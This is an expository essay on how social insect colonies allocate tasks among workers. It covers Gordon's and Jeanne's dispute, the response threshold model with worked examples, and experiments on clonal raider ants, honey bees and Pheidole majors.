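Gordon had objected that nobody had shown that colonies with efficient leaf-cutters reproduce more. She has collected that kind of evidence for the regulation of foraging. Her team has counted a population of about 300 harvester ant colonies since 1985 and used DNA to identify which colonies each queen's daughters founded. Gordon reports that colonies were more likely to have offspring colonies if they cut back their foraging on hot, dry days.

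Those colonies gave up food to save water. This did not seem to harm their survival, probably because a colony stores seeds for many months. The result is the opposite of what you would predict if you assumed that the best colony collects the most food. The evidence is correlational and covers only descent through daughter queens, because the team did not track the males.

Offspring colonies also tended to reduce foraging on the same days as their parent colonies, even though young queens fly too far for the colonies to meet. The offspring colonies probably inherit something that affects how their workers respond to contacts and weather. Early results from Gordon's group linked differences between colonies to chemicals that act in the ants' nervous systems. So contacts regulate foraging, but their effect depends on how readily the ants respond to them, which is partly a property of the ants.

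### Foraging for work

Nigel Franks and Chris Tofts proposed another way a worker's surroundings could determine its job, which they called "foraging for work" (*Foraging for work: how tasks allocate workers*, 1994). Under their proposal, each worker does whatever work it finds where it is, and if it finds none, it moves a little way and looks again. In a nest with the brood at the centre, food stores further out and the entrance at the edge, new adults would emerge among the brood and take up the work there. Older workers would then find less to do at the centre and drift outwards, while deaths among the foragers would leave work undone at the edge.

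Over time, the young ants end up nursing and the old ones foraging, although no ant has a built-in schedule for changing jobs. This could explain why workers usually change jobs in order of age, and why that order breaks down when the colony changes. If the foragers die, there is more work near the entrance, and younger ants reach it sooner. If the nurses disappear, an older ant that wanders inwards finds hungry larvae to feed.

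Evidence from the Florida harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex badius*, partly supports this view. Tschinkel and Hanley (2017), in *Vertical organization of the division of labor within nests*, marked workers and found foragers in the top 15 cm of the nest and most of the brood and its nurses in the deepest parts. Between these groups, "transfer workers" carried food down and excavated soil up. Marked transfer workers were later found foraging, and deaths among foragers regulate how quickly other workers move up to replace them.

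An ant's place in the nest can depend on its rank as well as on where there is work. In *Odontomachus brunneus*, workers contest the chance to reproduce. Powell and Tschinkel (1999), in *Ritualized conflict in Odontomachus brunneus and the generation of interaction-based task allocation*, found that these contests control where each ant goes in the nest, and that its location governs its task. Among bumble bees, body size matters too. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* reports that larger bees were more likely to forage, but that a bee's usual position in the nest was also associated with foraging after accounting for size.

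*Ant behavioral maturation is mediated by a stochastic transition* reports that most ants tracked as they matured were in one of two stable states, nurse or forager, and that the rest were moving quickly between them. The chance of making this change did not depend on age, which agrees with Franks and Tofts's view that workers have no timetable. But the speed of the change is a further difficulty for the idea of a slow outward drift.

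### Young bees that forage early

Some of the clearest experiments on how other workers affect an individual's job use honey bees. Researchers can set up a colony in which every worker has just emerged as an adult, so there are no older bees to forage. Some of the workers start foraging at about a week old, roughly two weeks earlier than usual, while the others continue to nurse.

In *Honeybee colony integration* (1992), Zhi-Yong Huang and Gene Robinson added older foragers to young colonies and found that fewer of the young bees foraged early. Foragers have more juvenile hormone than nurses do. Huang and Robinson proposed that a bee's level of the hormone tends to rise as she matures, but that contact with older bees slows the rise. When foragers die, young bees have less of this contact, so they mature faster and replace the lost foragers. Huang, Erika Plettner and Robinson (1998) found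 that the effect required physical contact and was weaker when they removed the older bees' mandibular glands.

These experiments support Gordon's claim that a worker's job depends on who else is available to do it. But a returning harvester ant prompts another ant to leave the nest within minutes, whereas contact with older bees changes a young bee's development over days. By the time she starts foraging, her body has changed as well. Her surroundings made her a forager by changing her internal state, so it would be misleading to treat the two as competing explanations.

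Some job changes take minutes rather than days. When researchers changed the mix of workers in small experimental colonies of the red imported fire ant, they found workers doing new tasks as little as five minutes later (*Family before work*). By the first observation, the proportions of ants nursing and foraging depended little on their previous jobs. The researchers used only medium-sized workers, which may be more flexible than minors or majors.

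All the bees in these young colonies are the same age and live in the same hive, yet only some start to forage early. The absence of older bees can't explain this difference. Chance contacts could account for part of it, or the bees may have differed from the start.

### The dispute over "division of labour"

Gordon objects to the phrase "division of labour" because she thinks it leads biologists to look for causes inside each worker. She says there is little evidence that individuals specialise persistently. Jeanne, a social wasp researcher, replies that biologists can use the phrase to describe a pattern without assuming anything about its cause. The entomologist Charles Michener had already defined the phrase in 1974 to include short-lived differences.

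Jeanne gives the example of two people who need to get bricks onto a roof to repair a chimney. If they each carry bricks up the ladder, they waste energy climbing and get in each other's way. The work goes faster if one stays on the ground and tosses bricks up to the other. They have then divided the labour, even if both are equally good at both jobs, and they could swap halfway through. A few ant and termite species similarly pass loads from worker to worker.

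The two people with the bricks are a good answer to Gordon's restaurant, because they divide the labour and are still interchangeable, which she treats as opposites. Her restaurant is fragile because the janitor can't cook, not because different people do different jobs on a given evening.

Jeanne also argues that even a complete account of contacts at the nest entrance would not explain why some ants wait there while others stay deeper in the nest. To explain that, Jeanne says, researchers need to know each worker's history. Genes and conditions during larval growth give workers different response thresholds, and experience adjusts these thresholds during adult life, so some workers are already more prepared than others to respond when a need arises.

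Gordon's approach does need an answer to this question, but the answer doesn't have to lie in larval growth. Franks and Tofts would say that an ant waits at the entrance because it found no work further in. In *Odontomachus brunneus*, the answer involves contests between adults. Jeanne also sharply distinguishes the history that prepares a worker from the events that trigger its behaviour now, yet counts an experience three minutes ago as history. A forager at the nest entrance responds to contacts over a period of about that length, so the distinction is hard to apply in the case Gordon has studied most.

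Ketcham argues that Gordon and Jeanne fail to address each other's arguments because they start from different research questions. Oster and Wilson asked, in effect, which proportions of castes would produce the best division of labour. Every answer has to mention castes, so the question excludes the possibility that a colony's behaviour comes mainly from interactions between similar workers. Gordon asks what determines which tasks the ants perform. The answer can include any combination of body size, age, inherited tendencies, contacts and the age of the colony.

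According to Ketcham, Jeanne took Gordon to mean that every worker is equally likely to respond to a need, and so mistook one possible answer to Gordon's question for the question itself. Gordon and two co-authors did build a model of identical workers in 1992, but they wanted to see how much such a colony could do, not because they thought real ants were identical. Gordon also co-wrote *Context-dependent expression of the foraging gene in field colonies of ants*, which treats differences between workers as part of task allocation. Ketcham notes that it found changes in gene activity over hours, as ants went about their day, and over weeks or months, as they matured.

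Ketcham is right that Gordon's question allows for differences between workers, but Jeanne's reading has some basis in Gordon's text. Gordon writes that people who talk about division of labour are looking for something that is not there, and she describes the parts of a distributed process as interchangeable. Ketcham, who sides with Gordon and thanks her for suggestions, also unfairly has Jeanne saying that an ant specialises in whatever it is doing at present. Jeanne wrote that to specialise means to concentrate on something.

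Much of this dispute is about what "division of labour" means. If the term refers only to a pattern, Gordon's marked ants showed it whenever they returned to the same job, and her experiments on what changed their behaviour are compatible with it. The two biologists also agree that contacts trigger behaviour and that workers' internal states affect their responses.

Gordon worries that the phrase biases research, but the evidence for this is stronger for the 1970s than for 2016. Oster and Wilson explicitly treated communication between workers as secondary to the evolution of castes. But by the time Gordon and Jeanne exchanged papers, researchers who used the phrase were also studying contacts, hormones and experience.

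Researchers still disagree about how much lasting differences between workers matter once conditions are known. To settle this, they need to put many workers in the same conditions and see whether they can predict which ones will change jobs, not just count how many change after a disturbance. *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance* reports such a test in a queenless ant species, using colonies set up with too many foragers or too many nurses. The shortage created the need for ants to switch jobs, but their past behaviour helped predict which of them did. In the colonies with too many foragers, the ants that turned to nursing were mostly those that had foraged least before. In the colonies with too many nurses, an ant's earlier nursing activity also helped predict whether she would start to forage.

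## The case that workers differ in how readily they respond

The colony's needs and the ants' own tendencies both seem to have affected which of the queenless ants changed jobs. The response threshold model combines these influences. It assumes that each task produces a stimulus, such as hunger in the larvae, which signals that the task needs doing. Workers differ in how strong the stimulus has to be before they are likely to act, and the stimulus weakens as they do the task.

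People who share a kitchen often end up dividing the washing-up by how much each of them minds dirty dishes. Whoever minds most washes them while the pile is small, so the others rarely see a pile big enough to bother them and may seem never to wash up. But if the first person goes away for a week, the pile grows until somebody else washes it.

The model therefore allows for both Gordon's current conditions and Jeanne's lasting differences between workers. It doesn't require workers with special bodies, although a major might well have a higher threshold for nursing than a minor.

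Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) studied a simple mathematical model in which workers' response thresholds never change. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, the same three researchers let thresholds change with practice. The rules are simple enough that engineers have also used them in robots.

### The two equations

Time in the model passes in short steps. In each step, a worker that is not busy takes up the task with probability

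*P* = *s*ʰ / (*s*ʰ + *T*ʰ).

Here *s* is the strength of the stimulus, *T* is the worker's threshold for that task, and *h* sets how steeply the response rises as the stimulus passes the threshold. When *s* equals *T*, the probability is one half for any *h*.

This kind of threshold acts like an on-off switch only when *h* is very large. A worker facing a stimulus half as strong as its threshold takes up the task one time in five when *h* = 2, and about one time in 257 when *h* = 8.

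The second equation describes how the colony's work changes the stimulus from one step to the next:

*s*(next) = *s* + *d* − *a*(active/*n*).

The stimulus grows by *d* in each step if nobody works. *Active* is the number of workers doing the task, and *n* is the number of workers in the colony. The workers' effectiveness, *a*, is the amount they would take off the stimulus in one step if all of them were working.

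Together the equations form a feedback loop. If too few ants are nursing, the larvae get hungrier and more ants start to nurse, which reduces the hunger. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* adds that differences between workers make the colony's response gradual. When the need is slight, only workers with low thresholds respond, and others join them as it grows. If all the workers had the same threshold and *h* were large, they would all start at about the same time.

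Each task has its own stimulus, and each worker has a separate threshold for every task. An ant with a low threshold for foraging and a high one for nursing will mostly forage. If its nestmates have other combinations, the colony has a division of labour.

The equations leave out the workers' locations, because every worker responds to the same *s*. That is reasonable for the temperature of a small nest but less so for a hole in one wall. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* notes that most models of this kind make the same assumption, and that the layout of tasks can produce short-term specialists even without thresholds. Theraulaz and colleagues regard their model as including Franks and Tofts's foraging for work as a special case, in which every worker has the same very low threshold. This is true of the thresholds, but in foraging for work an ant's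 job depends mainly on its location.

### What happens when the readiest workers leave

Suppose a colony has ten workers and one task. Five workers have a threshold of 10 and five have a threshold of 20. Let *h* be 2, and let each busy worker have a 0.2 chance of quitting at each step, so a spell of work lasts five steps on average.

When the stimulus is 5, the probability *P* that an idle worker starts work is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, in the low-threshold group and 25/(25 + 400), or about 0.06, in the high-threshold group. In a steady state, as many workers start as stop, so if *x* is the share of time a group spends working, (1 − *x*)*P* = 0.2*x* and *x* = *P*/(*P* + 0.2). The low-threshold workers are therefore active 50% of the time and the high-threshold workers 23%.

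On average, then, 3.6 of the ten ants are working at any moment. If *d* is 0.4 and *a* is 1.1, they reduce the stimulus as fast as the colony's needs increase it. The stimulus stays near 5 but fluctuates somewhat because workers start and stop by chance.

Without the five low-threshold workers, the other five have to meet the same total demand alone, so each must be active 73% of the time. They become that active only when their chance of starting reaches 0.53, which takes a stimulus of about 21.

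The second equation divides the number of active workers by *n*, so each ant counts for twice as much when the colony is half the size. Theraulaz and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the brood shrinks along with the workforce. To keep the total demand unchanged when the colony loses half its workers, *d* has to double to 0.8. If it stayed at 0.4, the stimulus would settle at only about 7, and the remaining workers would be active 36% of the time.

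| Workers in the colony | Stimulus settles near | Low-threshold workers active | High-threshold workers active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of each | 5 | 50% | 23% |
| Five high-threshold, same total demand | 21 | – | 73% |
| Five low-threshold, same total demand | 11 | 73% | – |
| Ten low-threshold | 3.6 | 36% | – |
| Ten high-threshold | 7.2 | – | 36% |

The two colonies of five do equal amounts of work. But if the stimulus is hunger, the larvae are twice as hungry in the colony of high-threshold workers, because those workers need a stronger stimulus to work as much.

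No ant's threshold changes after the removal, but an observer's view of the high-threshold group might. Someone who watched the original ten ants might think the group was meant for some other job, while someone who saw the colony only after the removal might take the same ants for its natural nurses. Wilson saw something similar in 1984, when he reduced the proportion of minors in *Pheidole* colonies and the majors took over much of their work. Bonabeau and colleagues showed that fixed thresholds could account for his observations.

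The compensation is limited because workers who quit one step in five are active at most 83% of the time, however strong the stimulus. Five of them can therefore do the work of only about 4.2 constantly active workers. If the colony needed more than that, the stimulus would keep rising.

### Thresholds that fall with practice

Fixed thresholds can't explain how workers that start out alike come to differ. In Theraulaz and colleagues' second model, a worker's threshold for a task falls while it does the task and rises while it does anything else. In their main example, thresholds can range from 1 to 1,000, falling by 10 per unit of time spent on the task and rising by 1 per unit of time spent off it. The two effects balance if a worker spends one eleventh of its time (about 9%) on the task, and a worker that spends more than that becomes readier to do the task again.

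One simulation had five identical workers and two tasks, and each worker started with a threshold of 500 for both. Small random disturbances, representing slightly different local conditions, gave some workers a little more of one task than the other, and practice then magnified the difference. Three workers ended up spending about 55% of their time on the first task and 5% on the second. The other two spent about 80% on the second and 5% on the first. They had to work harder than the other three because the tasks needed equal amounts of work. For all five, spending 5% of their time on a task was too little practice to keep their threshold for it down.

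Whether workers specialise depends on how fast they forget. In simulations with 100 workers, Theraulaz and colleagues varied the forgetting rate while keeping the sum of the learning and forgetting rates at 11. When the forgetting rate was below about 0.4, every worker became highly responsive to both tasks. When it was above 2, no workers specialised. Distinct groups of specialists appeared only at rates between these two values.

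Theraulaz and colleagues proposed testing whether thresholds are fixed or changing by removing the specialists in one task and later putting them back. In their simulation, they removed 50 of 100 workers. The others began to specialise in the neglected task if the absence lasted more than about 1,700 steps. If it lasted more than about 3,700 steps, they tended to keep doing that task even after the specialists returned. With fixed thresholds, the substitutes should go back to their old work however long the specialists had been away.

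They mention a wasp experiment in which O'Donnell removed the workers that fetched water and found a delay before others replaced them. The delay alone is not conclusive, because a stimulus takes time to build up even when thresholds are fixed.

More direct evidence that experience matters comes from an experiment on the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*. Experimenters arranged for some workers to find prey every time they foraged and for others always to fail. A month later, the successful ants were still exploring for food, while the unsuccessful ones had specialised in brood care. But both groups had practised foraging, and in Theraulaz and colleagues' equations practice lowers a worker's threshold whether or not the worker succeeds. The ants seem to have responded to the results of their foraging as well as to the amount they did.

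Long records of undisturbed ants also suggest that workers' tendencies last but are not permanent. Yamanaka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of mathematical models of response threshold through statistical characterisation*, glued tiny radio tags to 750 carpenter ants (*Camponotus japonicus*) in five colonies and counted their trips between the nest and a foraging area for about three months. A few ants made a large share of the trips. The ants' activity ranking was similar from one day to the next, with a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The ranking changed gradually, over about 30 to 45 days in the three colonies with queens and 65 to 100 days in the two without.

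Yamanaka and colleagues conclude that the fixed-threshold model does not describe their ants. The version they tested assumes that all members of a caste have nearly the same threshold, so chance alone should determine which ants work most, and the order should change quickly. Their results are evidence against that version but fit the broader idea that each worker has its own threshold. The slow changes in that order would also make sense if thresholds shifted with age or experience. However, the ants were 7 to 12 mm long, so body size may explain some of the lasting differences. The sensor also miscounted about 15% of trips in a check against video and could not distinguish foraging from wandering.

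### Ants with almost the same genes

To study thresholds without such complications, biologists need workers of the same size, age and ancestry. Clonal raider ants nearly meet these conditions. They have no queen, and all the workers lay eggs that develop without fertilisation, so colony members are genetically almost identical. The workers also lay at the same time, which produces batches of new workers of the same age.

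Ulrich (2019), in *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants*, describes an experiment that she and her colleagues published in 2018. They set up groups of one to sixteen ants, marked each ant with paint, and tracked the ants with cameras and software. According to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*, the observations lasted 45 days. Division of labour appeared in groups as small as six. In larger groups, individual ants were more specialised and differed more from one another, though all had the same genes and were the same age. Ants in larger groups also lived longer and had more offspring, and the offspring grew faster.

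The researchers expected to need a model in which ants influenced one another directly, and used the standard threshold model only as a baseline. But the threshold model easily reproduced their results, as long as the ants differed slightly to begin with.

The first equation suggests one reason why group size would matter. In the worked example, when the stimulus is 5, a low-threshold ant is more than three times as likely to start work as a high-threshold ant. When the stimulus is 40, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.80, so the two behave almost alike. In a tiny group, often no ant is working. The stimulus then climbs until almost any ant will respond, which hides the differences between them. A larger group can keep the stimulus low and steady, so the low-threshold ants do most of the work.

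The model also predicted that larger groups would keep conditions in the colony more stable, and the team found this when they went back to their data. Small groups often left their larvae unattended, and larger groups almost never did. Ulrich thinks this stability probably explains why larger groups did better.

That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that specialisation was responsible. Suppose each ant spends 70% of its time at the nest, independently of the others. A lone ant leaves the larvae unattended 30% of the time. With six such ants, the larvae are unattended less than 0.1% of the time, even if none of the ants specialises. Division of labour and reproductive success both rose with group size, and the experiment did not vary one while holding the other constant.

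### Three predictions that partly failed

The standard model did less well in a harder test by Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*. They tracked 120 colonies of clonal raider ants, some of which mixed two types of worker that differed in one known respect. These colonies combined two clonal lines, A and B, or ants about one month old with ants about three months old, or ordinary workers with "intercastes", which are larger and have more egg-producing tubes in their ovaries. For each comparison, the researchers also tracked colonies of each type alone. They compared the clonal lines twice, once with larvae from each line.

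Each colony had 8 or 16 workers and as many larvae, and a camera photographed it about every seven minutes. The researchers used how widely each ant's positions were spread as an indirect measure of its task, since nursing ants stay beside the larvae while ants that forage or carry out waste move around the dish. Earlier work had shown that this spread increases when a colony needs more food.

To make their predictions, they first simulated two types of worker with average thresholds of 10 and 20, as in the worked example, but with some variation within each type. The last two rows of the table above show why average activity should not depend on the type of worker. Ten low-threshold ants living on their own are active 36% of the time, and so are ten high-threshold ants, because both groups face the same amount of work. The types differ only when they live together, where low-threshold ants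 are active 50% of the time and high-threshold ants 23%. Mixed colonies should therefore have a stronger division of labour.

| Prediction | What happened in the ant colonies |
|---|---|
| Mixed colonies have a stronger division of labour | Yes when ages or body types were mixed; in only half of the comparisons when clonal lines were mixed |
| All colonies have the same average behaviour | No; in separate colonies, line A stayed closer to the nest than line B, and young ants closer than old ones |
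| The two types differ more when they live together | Yes for intercastes and ordinary workers; no change for young and old ants; the two clonal lines became more alike |

The result for the clonal lines is the hardest to reconcile with the simple model because it is the opposite of the model's prediction. The ants may have copied one another, but Ulrich and colleagues found that differences in the ants' efficiency at the task could also explain the result without copying.

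In a variation on the worked example, all the ants have a threshold of 10, but one type does twice as much work as the other in the same time. In separate colonies, the slower ants are active 36% of the time and the faster ants only 18%, because they meet the same demand with half the effort. When five of each share a colony, they all face the same stimulus with the same threshold, so the difference in activity disappears and they are all active 24% of the time. The fast ants now work more than they did on their own, making up for the slow ones.

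Differences in efficiency therefore make ants behave more alike in mixed colonies, while differences in threshold make them behave less alike. Ulrich and colleagues could reproduce all three outcomes by changing the balance between these two effects. Efficiency mattered more for clonal lines, thresholds mattered more for body type, and the two roughly cancelled out for age.

The effect of living together also depended on the larvae. With larvae from line A, living together changed the behaviour of A workers more than that of B workers, but with larvae from line B, it changed both about equally. The expanded model produced this asymmetry when larvae from different lines created different levels of demand, one of them too high for the less efficient workers to meet on their own.

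This version fits much better, but Ulrich and colleagues added the extra differences after thresholds alone had failed. They did not measure how efficiently the A and B ants worked or how much care each kind of larva demanded. They acknowledge that the model can only suggest possible mechanisms, although the patterns appear over a wide range of parameter values. Earlier work also gave some independent reason to think the larvae played a part, because it found that a larva's final size depends on the combination of its own clonal line and its carers'. A stronger test would be to try proportions other than half and half, for which the expanded model makes new predictions.

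Even if the details turn out to be wrong, the experiment shows that it is hard to infer an ant's threshold from how busy it is. An ant that seldom forages may have a high threshold, or it may live with efficient foragers that keep the stimulus low, whether or not it is efficient itself.

### Which ants sting an intruder

One way around this problem is to present ants with a stimulus that their own work doesn't reduce. Li, Wang and colleagues did this in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* (2025) by putting a dead worker of another ant species into colonies of four or eight clonal raider ants. The raider ants were all 77 days old and came from one clonal line and one stock colony. In pilot experiments, raider ants had attacked dead workers of the other species but had not eaten them, so they were not simply responding to food.

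Each of the 36 colonies received a fresh intruder three times, an hour apart. The researchers recorded how often each ant touched the intruder, and how often and for how long it tried to sting. They scored stinging relative to the number of encounters, because an ant that walks around more meets the intruder more often.

The differences were large. In a single trial, one ant met the intruder 14 times and never tried to sting it, while another tried in 13 of 18 encounters, for a total of more than ten minutes. The differences were also fairly consistent across trials. In colonies of eight, ants' ranks had a correlation of 0.28 between the first and second trials and 0.46 between the second and third. In colonies of four, the correlations were 0.17, which could easily be chance, and 0.41.

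Li and colleagues also tested whether the stingers were just bolder or more active ants. Ants that explored more before the trials met the intruder more often, but were not detectably more likely to sting it when they met it. Colonies with pupae made more stinging attempts than colonies with no young, but the stinging was no more concentrated in a few specialists. This suggests that having pupae to protect made the whole colony more ready to attack.

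Li and colleagues interpret the consistent differences between ants as probable differences in response thresholds. Their trials are better evidence for this than a record of which ants forage, because the researchers controlled the stimulus and accounted for the number of encounters. But all three trials took place within a few hours, so they can't show whether the differences last. The researchers also used only one kind of intruder. To find each ant's threshold, they would need to present weaker and stronger threats and see at what strength the ant began to respond.

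The ants were also in groups, which can alter how they respond. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, warmed the floor beneath clonal raider ants and found that a colony of 36 workers usually left its nest together once the floor reached about 34 °C. Among colonies of 10 to 200 ants, larger ones left at higher temperatures. The ants' decisions to leave were strongly correlated, and in Gal and Kronauer's model, the colony's threshold arises from ants exciting and restraining one another. So an ant's apparent threshold in a group may depend partly on how many nestmates it has and what they are doing.

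### What sets a threshold

*Ants in a Labyrinth* reports good evidence of response thresholds in ants, bees, wasps and termites, and says these thresholds vary with genes, body form, hormones and development. It also notes a lack of direct evidence that colonies with a wide range of thresholds have higher fitness.

The usual causes don't easily explain why some ants stung the intruder, since the ants shared the same genes, age and surroundings. Li and colleagues suggest that small chance variations in temperature or feeding during larval growth might produce slight differences between ants, which experience and contact with other ants could later enlarge. They call the origin of such differences an important unanswered question.

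More is known about how readiness changes with age. In *Ancient feeding-related neuropeptides regulate alloparenting in ants*, Paul, Kay and colleagues (2026) found that 12-day-old clonal raider ants spent about 42% of their time touching larvae, while four-month-old ants spent 19% and foraged far more. When the researchers shut each ant in a narrow corridor with a single larva, young ants still spent nearly twice as much time with it as old ones. This difference can't be due to where the ants were in the nest or how much work their nestmates had left them.

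They then treated ants with 61 of the neuropeptides (small signalling molecules in the nervous system) that they had identified from the ant's genes. Two remained after a second, stricter round of tests. Neuropeptide F increased the time ants spent with larvae, and allatostatin A reduced it. Lowering the activity of the gene for either molecule had the opposite effect. As ants age, neuropeptide F falls and allatostatin A rises in some of the same parts of the brain.

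This is strong evidence that an ant's internal state alters its response to the same larva. However, the injections affected only the early part of each test, when ants stay close to the larva. The researchers also measured an ant's response to one larva rather than to larvae in different degrees of need. The two molecules might also differ between nestmates of the same age, but the experiment compared young ants with old ones and did not test that.

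The stimulus a researcher measures also matters. *Reappraising Social Insect Behavior through Aversive Responsiveness and Learning* reports two cases in honey bees that seem to show the reverse of a common summary of the model, that the workers with the lowest threshold for a stimulus do the related task. Guard bees responded only to the strongest electric shocks, and nectar foragers respond only to the most concentrated sugar solutions, while bees that respond to weak solutions tend to collect pollen.

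These results are a bigger problem for the usual summary than for the equations. In the equations, the stimulus is the colony's need for a task, whereas a drop of sugar water is a sample of food. A bee that ignores weak solutions may still respond readily to a shortage of nectar but be particular about which flowers she visits. Similarly, an electric shock may be a poor substitute for whatever prompts a bee to guard the entrance. So measuring a bee's sensitivity to sugar or shocks in the laboratory does not necessarily give the threshold used in the equations.

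### The Weak Worker Hypothesis

Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025), in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, propose a general explanation for why thresholds differ. They think the workers most vulnerable to a source of stress are the first to do something about it. A bee that tolerates heat badly, for example, would start fanning her wings to cool the hive before the others do. If different workers are vulnerable to different stresses, they would take on different tasks, giving the colony a division of labour.

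Vulnerability could lower a threshold in more than one way. Heat might begin to harm the bee, and the harm might prompt her to fan or make her more sensitive to temperature. Alternatively, vulnerable animals might have evolved to react before any harm occurs. A link between vulnerability and a low threshold would have been useful to the solitary ancestors of social insects, which had only themselves to protect.

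The hypothesis could also explain the effects of practice without learning. If doing a job repeatedly makes a worker more susceptible to the stress that prompts it, her threshold will fall.

Herman and colleagues tested the idea on two honey bee hives in Edmonton, Canada. They blew air at 45 °C into each hive until bees at the entrance began to fan, which took about four and a half minutes. They collected 42 fanners and, as controls, 41 bees near the entrance that were not fanning. After keeping all the bees at 33 °C overnight, they put each one in a tube, lowered the tubes into water at 48 °C and timed how long the bees survived. The observers did not know which bees had been fanning.

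The fanners died significantly sooner than the controls, as the hypothesis predicts. Herman and colleagues call the result preliminary, and two hives are too few to support a firmer conclusion. They knew the ages of only some of the bees. If bees at one age both fan more and tolerate heat less, age could explain the result without any direct link between fanning and heat tolerance. The fanners came from the hive entrance and the controls from just inside, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. Fanning itself might have weakened the bees, although the researchers reduced this risk by catching them soon after they started.

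Even if the link is real for fanning, it may not hold for every job. Herman and colleagues doubt that it applies to guards, which may need strong bodies to fight, or to bees that remove diseased brood, which may need more resistance to infection than their nestmates. They also expect it to be weaker where workers respond to signals of a stress rather than to the stress itself. Nursing seems to be an example, since a nurse feeding a hungry larva may not be hungry herself.

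Herman and colleagues think foraging may provide the strongest evidence. Honey bee foragers are among the first workers to die when deprived of food, and young bees whose fat reserves run low start foraging early. But when Paul and colleagues starved 12-day-old clonal raider ants for eight days, the ants spent more time with larvae than well-fed ants of the same age. An earlier study found that well-fed ants of this species also forage more than starved ones. Paul and colleagues suggest this may be connected with the ants' unusual life cycle, in which the whole colony regularly stops foraging and goes hungry while it produces eggs.

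## Whether a worker's body fixes its behaviour

Clonal raider ants have nearly identical bodies, so experiments on them can't show how much a special body matters. Species with majors and minors provide a better test, because that is where bodies are most likely to fix behaviour. Suppose a colony loses most of its minors. If majors are built for defence and little else, they should carry on as before while the larvae go hungry. If current conditions decide what a worker does, the majors should soon start nursing. If majors have high thresholds for nursing, they should start only once the larvae are hungrier than usual.

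The claim that a worker's body fixes its behaviour can mean that the body limits what the worker can do. A *Pheidole dentata* major, for example, probably cannot lay a trail to an enemy. The claim can also mean that development biases the worker towards some of the tasks it can do. Conditions then determine which task within its limits it does at a given time. So a major that never nurses might be unable to nurse, reluctant to nurse, or left with no nursing to do by the minors around it.

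### Removing the minors

In 1984 Wilson compared ten *Pheidole* species from the Americas, Asia and Africa. The minors behaved much the same in all of them, but the majors performed between 4 and 19 kinds of act, depending on the species. Majors tended to perform more kinds in species where they made up more of the workforce, which Wilson took as support for caste ergonomics.

He then changed the mix of workers in three of the species. *Pheidole* colonies in his study normally had 3 to 20 minors for each major, and he reduced this to less than one. Within an hour the majors were performing 1.4 to 4.5 times as many kinds of act, and their rate of activity had risen by a factor of 15 to 30. When he restored the original mix, the majors went back to their old behaviour about as quickly.

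The majors restored at least 75% of the activity that the colonies had lost with the minors. Queens continued to lay eggs, and larvae grew into adults. These majors could evidently nurse well enough to raise young, so their bodies didn't strictly limit them to other tasks. This doesn't show that they nursed as well as minors, because a count of acts doesn't measure how well an ant performs each one.

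Wilson kept the idea of castes, calling the majors an emergency stand-by caste. He distinguished the "elasticity" of a worker's behaviour from the "resiliency" of the colony, which depends on how elastic each caste is. Natural selection could well favour majors that can nurse in a crisis. But this flexibility makes a major's body a poor guide to what it will do when the colony changes.

Fixed thresholds could explain the majors' response, but *Between-caste aversion as a basis for division of labor* (Wilson, 1985) gives evidence of another mechanism. Wilson had noticed that when he returned minors to a colony, the majors soon left the brood and seemed to be avoiding the minors.

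To measure this, Wilson set up groups of 40 *Pheidole pubiventris* workers with a queen and 20 eggs, larvae and pupae. In most groups, majors made up either 25% or 75% of the workers. When one ant touched another with its antennae, he noted whether it turned away, defined as turning at least 90 degrees before walking more than four body lengths.

| Ant that made contact | Ant it touched | Share of majors in the group | Turned away near the brood | Turned away elsewhere |
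|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Minor | 25% | 35 of 42 | 3 of 55 |
| Major | Minor | 75% | 67 of 121 | 8 of 71 |
| Major | Major | 75% | 14 of 63 | 14 of 155 |
| Minor | Major | 75% | 8 of 108 | 7 of 71 |

Majors avoided minors near the brood but hardly anywhere else. A brief condition, such as touching a minor, therefore helps determine what a major does. Minors did not avoid anyone, so the two castes also differ in their biases. This result fits both Gordon's emphasis on contacts and Jeanne's emphasis on lasting differences between workers.

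Avoidance may be only part of the explanation. Near the brood, majors turned away from 83% of the minors they touched when minors were plentiful but from 55% when minors were scarce. Perhaps larvae that need more care make a major less willing to leave, as the threshold model would imply. All the ants came from one colony collected near Manaus, Brazil, so the balance between avoidance and the larvae's influence might differ in other colonies.

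### Majors that do not step in

The European ant *Pheidole pallidula* behaves quite differently. For *Social Task Regulation in the Dimorphic Ant, Pheidole pallidula* (2010), Sempo and Detrain made 56 small colonies without queens, each with 100 workers. Majors made up 10% to 90% of the workers, compared with 10% to 12% in the colonies they had collected in southern France. Two days after giving the ants brood, the researchers scanned each nest five times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. and recorded which of 38 behaviours each ant inside was performing.

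The majors did not respond to the loss of minors. About 40 to 50% of them were active whatever the mix of majors and minors, and they spent no more of their time on brood care and other social behaviour when minors were scarce. The remaining minors became slightly more active. Total social behaviour was lower in every altered mix than in colonies with the natural 10% of majors.

But these majors had always done nearly everything that minors did. Brood care made up about 10% of majors' recorded behaviour in colonies where majors were the large majority, and about 20% of minors' recorded behaviour in colonies where minors were the large majority.

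Sempo and Detrain never saw majors lick eggs, feed larvae, or carry or roll pupae. Minors rarely did these things either, with each making up less than 1% of their recorded behaviour. The comparison used about 2,500 observations of each caste. If majors performed one of these acts once in every thousand observations, and the observations were independent, the chance of never seeing it would be about 8% (0.999^2500). A few of the gaps could therefore be due to chance, although several together suggest that majors do at least some of these things less often than minors. *P. pallidula* majors also do not lay recruitment trails, and this is more likely to reflect a limit on what they can do.

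The same sampling problem affects Wilson's count of behaviours. Sempo and Detrain point out that his longest list of behaviours for majors came from colonies made up only of majors, where he observed more than 500 of them, up to 20 times as many as in colonies with a natural mix. Someone who watches more ants will see more rare behaviours, even if no ant has changed what it does. In Sempo and Detrain's own data, this effect was enough to explain why majors seemed to do more kinds of task when there were more of them.

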